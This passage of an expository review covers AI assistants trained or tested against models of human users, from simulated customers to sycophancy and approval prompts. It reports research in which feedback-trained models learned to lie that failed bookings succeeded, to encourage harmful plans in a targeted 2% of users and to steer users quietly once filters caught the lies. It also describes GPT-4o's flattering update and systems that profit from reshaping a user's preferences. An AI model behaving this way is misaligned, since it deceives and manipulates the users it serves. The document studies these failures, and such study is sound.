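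CollabLLM's training also used a role-playing simulator, yet people preferred the resulting assistant. The two findings are compatible because the studies used different base models, simulators and rewards, and only CollabLLM's reward explicitly penalised long conversations. People in the CollabLLM study also rated a single assistant instead of comparing two. It is unclear how much of CollabLLM's benefit came from predicting users well and how much came from a reward that favoured questions and brevity.

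A larger simulator produced a significantly better assistant when it was trained on real messages, raising the win rate on WildBench to 75.0%, but not when it was a role-playing model. Even a faithful simulator reflects how people replied to the assistants they had at the time. The WildChat messages that Suh and colleagues used for training date from April 2023 to May 2024, when people were writing to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The assistant did equally well with a second simulator based on later conversations, but Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator must stay realistic as training changes the assistant's behaviour.

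### Simulated customers

Developers also use simulated users to test assistants. In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent works for an airline or an online shop. It has to follow company policy, look things up in a database and deal with a customer, whom a language model plays from written instructions. An automatic check then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. A successor, tau2-bench, lets the simulated customer take actions as well as talk.

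Testing alone does not optimise the agent, so a benchmark of this kind meets only the second condition. It meets both if developers keep whichever version of an agent scores best, or train the agent on such conversations. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that training systems have begun to use such conversations. It also describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes part of the task.

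Two studies replaced the simulated customer with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen these tasks to cover the full range of difficulty, so the agent succeeded half the time on average with simulated customers.

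With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The overall difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of this may be chance, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of just five simulated runs. An agent that fails a task five times in a row will often do better on the next attempt, whoever plays the customer.

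The differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way, since everyone's tasks came from the same set. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator's results matched the second group's less closely. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points. Differences between countries were not significant.

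Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was to blame in 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. A developer relying on the simulator would therefore work on the agent's execution and neglect how it handles confused customers.

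Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 tau-bench tasks with 451 people and with 31 user simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the main agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. People were often curt, and 29% of their messages counted as short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, and to politely try another approach after a mistake instead of complaining.

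The best simulator scored 76.0 on Zhou and colleagues' 100-point index of similarity to human users, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Better language models were not reliably better simulators. A prompt that used the findings to tell one model how people behave made it more humanlike in some respects, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Models built specially to imitate users also did poorly, which seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' results. UserLM-8B, which was trained on the same WildChat conversations, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. All four specialised models produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the detailed instructions for the customer's role, not to greater realism. A simulator that works well for open-ended chat may therefore work poorly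 for customer service tasks, such as returning a purchase.

In both studies, the people were also playing customers from written instructions, so the gap between simulators and customers with real money at stake could be larger or smaller. The automatic check also often disagreed with people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it counted as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it counted as successes to be failed or only partly successful. The comparison between simulators and people uses the same check for both, but neither success rate measures how many customers got what they wanted.

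### Training for approval

An assistant can also learn to maximise the user's approval directly. The user's reaction is then both the reply and the payoff, so U(m, r) = r in the notation of the merging game. If a fixed program predicts the reaction, this design meets both conditions after a single turn.

Training a chat assistant on a model of its user looks almost the same as ordinary preference training, which also rewards a predicted human judgement. The important difference is that the judgement is the user's rather than a paid annotator's. The assistant usually knows nothing about an individual annotator, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general. Users tell the assistant about themselves, which lets it adapt its answers to win a particular user's approval.

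Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied where this can lead. They repeatedly trained a safety-tuned Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, approved of encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.
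- **Booking.** A booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they had tried it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

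In these experiments, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour with their ratings. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from what they had said about themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Because the model could tell the groups apart, telling the 2% what they wanted to hear didn't lower its ratings from the other 98%.

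The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference to the therapy model, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Existing tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original.

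A bad model of how people respond caused most of the failures in driving. With chat assistants, predicting the user more accurately makes the harm worse, because the assistant succeeds by identifying which users it can please with bad advice.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, partly for ethical reasons, and chose the susceptible users' preferences themselves. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can find such users, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found with real annotators that preference training can teach a model to convince people that wrong answers are right.

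Later work with real users has found milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether the user would react with a heart. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. Han and colleagues then gave the prediction a small or a larger weight alongside helpfulness and safety. Hearts rose in live tests by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

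The chatbot also started to end its messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when too much weight was put on hearts. People often send a heart when they close a friendly conversation, so a program that has learned from past hearts will score a goodbye highly. The same kind of error affects a driving planner whose predictor has learned from completed merges. The heart predictor had been accurate for versions of the chatbot not trained to win hearts, but it became less reliable once the chatbot was optimised against it.

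Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used such predictions more sparingly in Meta's social chat characters. They trained programs to predict several reactions, including whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy and used only two, the chances of another message and of a thumbs-up, to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators. In week-long tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. An average like this couldn't reveal a model that treated one user in fifty differently, and a week is a short time to see whether people come to regret the extra conversation.

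### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model strikingly eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

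OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

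The episode fits the test only in part. OpenAI describes ordinary preference training, in which reward signals rate one response at a time, with no simulated conversation to follow. The additional signal came from users' thumbs ratings, and using past ratings to score a new answer requires some prediction of how users would rate it. To that extent, the assistant was learning to elicit a reaction from its user, as Meta's chatbot was. But the thumbs ratings were one signal among several, and OpenAI doesn't say how much weight they had. Its account also doesn't suggest that the model had learned to single out susceptible people, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

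OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of real users, who seemed to like it, so a poor simulator can't explain why the company missed the problem. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company went with the users' ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In leader-follower terms, it had measured the follower's first response accurately and treated it as a guide to later ones.

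### Users whose preferences change

OpenAI also said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This raises a difficulty that doesn't arise in a single merge, because over months an assistant can change what satisfies a person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formalism for this case, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. Alongside the outside situation s, it tracks the person's state of mind θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action a can change both:

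(s′, θ′) is drawn from T(s, θ, a)

Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same action can be good under one θ and bad under another. The formalism doesn't determine which θ's reward function should be used to evaluate actions. Designers have to choose, and their choice also determines which kinds of influence the system will seek.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now values seeing them at −100 each time, but as a believer he would value it at 100. Showing him nothing is worth 0. If each step is scored by the values Bob holds at that step, converting him gives −100 at first and 100 at every later step. The total over H steps is 100 × (H − 2), so converting him scores higher than showing him nothing when there are at least three steps. If every step is scored by the values Bob ends up with,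 converting him scores higher even with only one step.

In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and stay one, however unhappy he is. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system and find a flaw in each.

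| Scoring rule | Whose judgement counts | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores any objections he had before the system changed him |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can hold him to views he would have outgrown, or make his later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping him develop further, and can still push the poet into poetry |
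| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter his development | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and ignores delayed harm |
| Privileged | A version of him that the designers consider right | Designers must choose the version, and serving it can still turn him into someone else |
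| Unambiguously desirable | Every version he could become, each of which must do at least as well as with no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already use some of these rules implicitly. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time rule. Standard preference training resembles the final rule, because annotators judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

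Planning further ahead can help or hurt. Clickbait attracts attention but later erodes trust, so a system that plans over a longer period has an incentive to avoid it. But a longer period also gives the system time to change a person and benefit from the result, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues proved this for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible states of mind and can change only from one to the other. In these cases, a system that follows the real-time rule will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it could also encourage an assistant to change users so that they don't tire of flattery.

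They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without first deciding which wishes should take priority. Their formalism also simplifies how people change. Sagheb and colleagues point out that it lets a person's preferences shift but keeps the rule for those shifts fixed. A user who has caught his assistant flattering him may stop being moved by its praise, and a rule fitted to his earlier conversations would not predict that.

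## What language-model agents expect of people

An agent that runs on a language model may assume that people will give best responses even if no engineer has written a response model for it. Its predictions about people come from the model's training. If those predictions lean towards sensible choices, the agent makes much the same assumption as the 2016 car planner, but the assumption isn't written in its code.

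### Predicting how people gamble

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests for this assumption with choices between gambles. Suppose a person can choose either $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value takes it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

The human choices came from choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems in which people saw all the probabilities and learned the results. They asked five language models which option a person would choose. The table shows how well the models' predictions, made with step-by-step reasoning, matched two things, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

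| | Correlation with highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

The GPT models' predictions followed expected value much more closely than Llama-3-70B's did, but were hardly any better at matching people. The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 somewhat overstates the difference, because the models gave one definite answer per problem, while the human figure is based on percentages, which can't match a definite rule as closely.

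Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but no more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with expected value fell to 0.41, and its correlation with people's choices fell slightly, to 0.60. Its answers were consistent with it sometimes ignoring the probabilities.

The question may have encouraged rational predictions by describing the person as having "the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of men and women of various ages, and then those of a monkey. The predictions for men and women correlated with people's real choices at 0.53 to 0.55, while those for the monkey correlated with people's choices at 0.63.

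A second experiment tested the reverse inference, from a choice to a preference. Someone who picks a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four other colours probably likes black sweets, but taking the only bag on offer shows nothing about what a person likes. The language models compared 47 such choices in pairs, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. People's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with a model of rational choice.

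People also interpret one another's choices as rational, even though they often don't choose rationally themselves. A developer who checks an agent's predictions by eye may therefore find them convincing, because both wrongly assume that people choose rationally. However, Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, so they could not directly compare people's predictions with the models'.

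No one appears to have published a repeat of the gambling experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is about the choices models make for themselves. In the original experiment, these were almost as rational as the models' predictions of people (0.93 for GPT-4o). *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that most current models still choose almost entirely by expected value, although Claude Opus 5 strongly avoided risk in six of thirteen scenarios. This evidence is indirect, because a model that chooses by expected value could still predict that people won't.

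### Guessing two thirds of the average

Players who overestimate other people's rationality can lose a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. If people chose at random, the average would be about 50, so 33 would be a good guess. If everyone guessed 33, 22 would be better, then 15, and so on down to 0. If fractions are allowed, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

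Real players stop reasoning much earlier. In an experiment by the economist Rosemarie Nagel, students' guesses averaged 36.7. If one fully rational player joined 17 students with this average and picked 0, the group's average would be 34.7 and the winning number would be 23.1. Anyone who picked a number from 1 to 46 would be closer than the rational player, whose best guess would have been 24.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave this game to five language models and described their opponents to them. The table shows the models' average guesses in three 18-player versions. The top row shows roughly the best guess, which is two thirds of the average people chose in the original experiments.

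| | Undergraduates | First-year undergraduates | Game theory conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number to aim for | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models are more sophisticated players than people, because their guesses are usually below the human average. But a player who predicts people correctly should also guess below their average. Compared with the best guess, the models' guesses were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Llama guessed too low because it greatly overestimated the undergraduates' reasoning, while both GPT models guessed too high because they underestimated the game theorists'.

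All five models changed their guesses when told who their opponents were. They guessed lower against the conference audience than against first-year students, and lower against people who scored high on a test of careful reasoning than against people who scored low. Some lowered their guesses far too much. Against the high scorers, Gemini's average guess was 0.4 and Llama's was 0.5, although even the game theorists had averaged 19.

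It is unclear how much of this adjustment comes from predicting opponents. The instructions also told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, so a model might have guessed lower because it was playing a game theorist. The opponents were only described to the models, which did not play against real people.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against records of real people playing the game. The best models won 17% of sessions, Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. How good these rates are depends on group size, since a player in a group of ten would win one session in ten by chance. Knowing more economics did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 answered 95.6% of questions from an economics olympiad correctly but won 8% of sessions, while GPT-4.1 answered 78.4% correctly and won 17%. The test does not show whether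 the 2026 models adjust to a description of their opponents.

In some games, a player loses nothing by overestimating an opponent's reasoning. When two players try to guess a fraction of their average guess, the lower number always wins, so 0 is a safe choice against anyone. In Alekseenko and colleagues' experiment, none of the models' explanations included this reasoning, and the models guessed between 19 and 26 on average against a first-year student.

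People make a similar assumption about machines. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people playing the guessing game against language models expected the models to reason well.

### Asking for approval

Many agents stop before a risky step, show the person the planned action and wait for a yes or no. The agent moves first and the person replies. This protects the person only if they read the request and refuse when they should. Similarly, the machine in the off-switch game gained nothing by asking someone who approved everything.

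Each request also takes time. Suppose that one command in 1,000 would destroy 1,000 minutes of work, or about two working days, and that answering a request takes ten seconds. Someone who catches every dangerous command saves an average of one minute of work per request, much more than the ten seconds spent answering. Someone who catches 13.6% of them saves only about eight seconds and would be better off without the requests.

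*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and in each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

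The testers worked in a special environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Careful people would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They have opinions about plans, which concern what they want built. Permission requests may number in the hundreds a day, and many users had stopped answering them. A quarter of interactive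 sessions started with the requests switched off.

Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue". A request that protects the user from one bad command also gets him used to saying yes, so he may respond very differently to the sixtieth request than to the first. The program's permission settings determined when it asked for approval, so anything the language model could have predicted about tired reviewers made no difference.

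Anthropic's solution was to ask users for approval less often. In March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which an automatic check replaces most requests. It became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August, and Anthropic announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. A classifier, itself a language model, judges riskier actions such as system commands. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program resumes asking for approval. The remaining requests are therefore more likely to concern something unusual, so people have more reason to read them.

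The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the testers' experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The check no longer depends on the user's attention, but it still requires a correct guess about what the user wants.

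These are a company's figures about its own product, and the company benefits when its agents can work longer without interruption. It also advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. The experiment still gives good reason to doubt that a long series of approval requests amounts to human oversight.

### Whether it is enough to ask

Language models learn from text containing many descriptions of human error, including accounts of bad bets, research on biases and complaints about people who click without reading. A model may therefore already be able to predict people's mistakes, in which case developers would only need to ask it what people are likely to do instead of what would be sensible.

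The monkey result supports this, since changing one word made GPT-4o's predictions more accurate. So does a version of the gambling experiment in which Liu and colleagues asked the models what percentage of people would choose each option, instead of what one person would choose. This cut GPT-4-Turbo's squared error by about a quarter and GPT-4o's by about a fifth. However, the correlations between these two models' predictions and people's choices did not improve, and both Llama models' errors increased. The GPT models' improvement may have come mostly from making less extreme forecasts. If 60% of people choose an option, a forecast of 70% has a smaller error than a forecast of 100%, even if the model is no better at predicting which gambles people prefer.

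Models can also reproduce the direction of a human bias but not its size. In one forecasting task in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the best strategy was to ignore the latest random change. On average, people adjusted their forecasts by 59% of that change. All the models overreacted too, but less than people did.

More advanced language models don't consistently respond more like people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that they did in tasks about preferences, but often answered more rationally in tasks about beliefs. To predict a person's choices, an agent needs to account for both preferences and beliefs, because those choices depend on what the person wants and expects to happen.

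Language models have more trouble reproducing the variation in people's responses than the typical response. Huang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the leading general-purpose models' predictions was only 53% to 70% of that of human responses. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, reached 93% but was among the worst at predicting individuals. An agent that underestimates how much people vary can be right about the average user and still be unprepared for one who does something rare and harmful, like the driver who keeps speed.

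*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) found two exceptions among language models answering questions about consumer spending. GLM Flash and Argon matched both the typical human answer and the spread of answers well, while most language models matched the spread poorly. Specialised decision models did better still.

Further training improves models' predictions of people more clearly than careful prompting does. Huang and colleagues trained two models on about 650,000 examples, mostly records of people's choices and survey answers. The models' match to the overall distribution of human responses improved by 46% to 63%, and their predictions of individuals improved by 4% to 12%. The training may have drawn out knowledge that the models already had but that ordinary questions had not revealed.

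A planner also needs to know how people would respond to something it has not yet tried, and a model that matches people's current choices may not predict this. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products, described either as a treat or as a practical purchase. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when it was described as a treat. The paper tested a theory that people do this because they care less about price and more about quality when buying a treat. Among the ten models whose sensitivity to price and quality could be measured, both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and description. These were the models' own choices, and they were compared with a theory of human choice, not with people's answers to the same questions. But if a model's predictions of shoppers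 had the same flaw, a shop using it could correctly estimate how many people buy an expensive jam today and still misjudge how many would buy it after a price rise.
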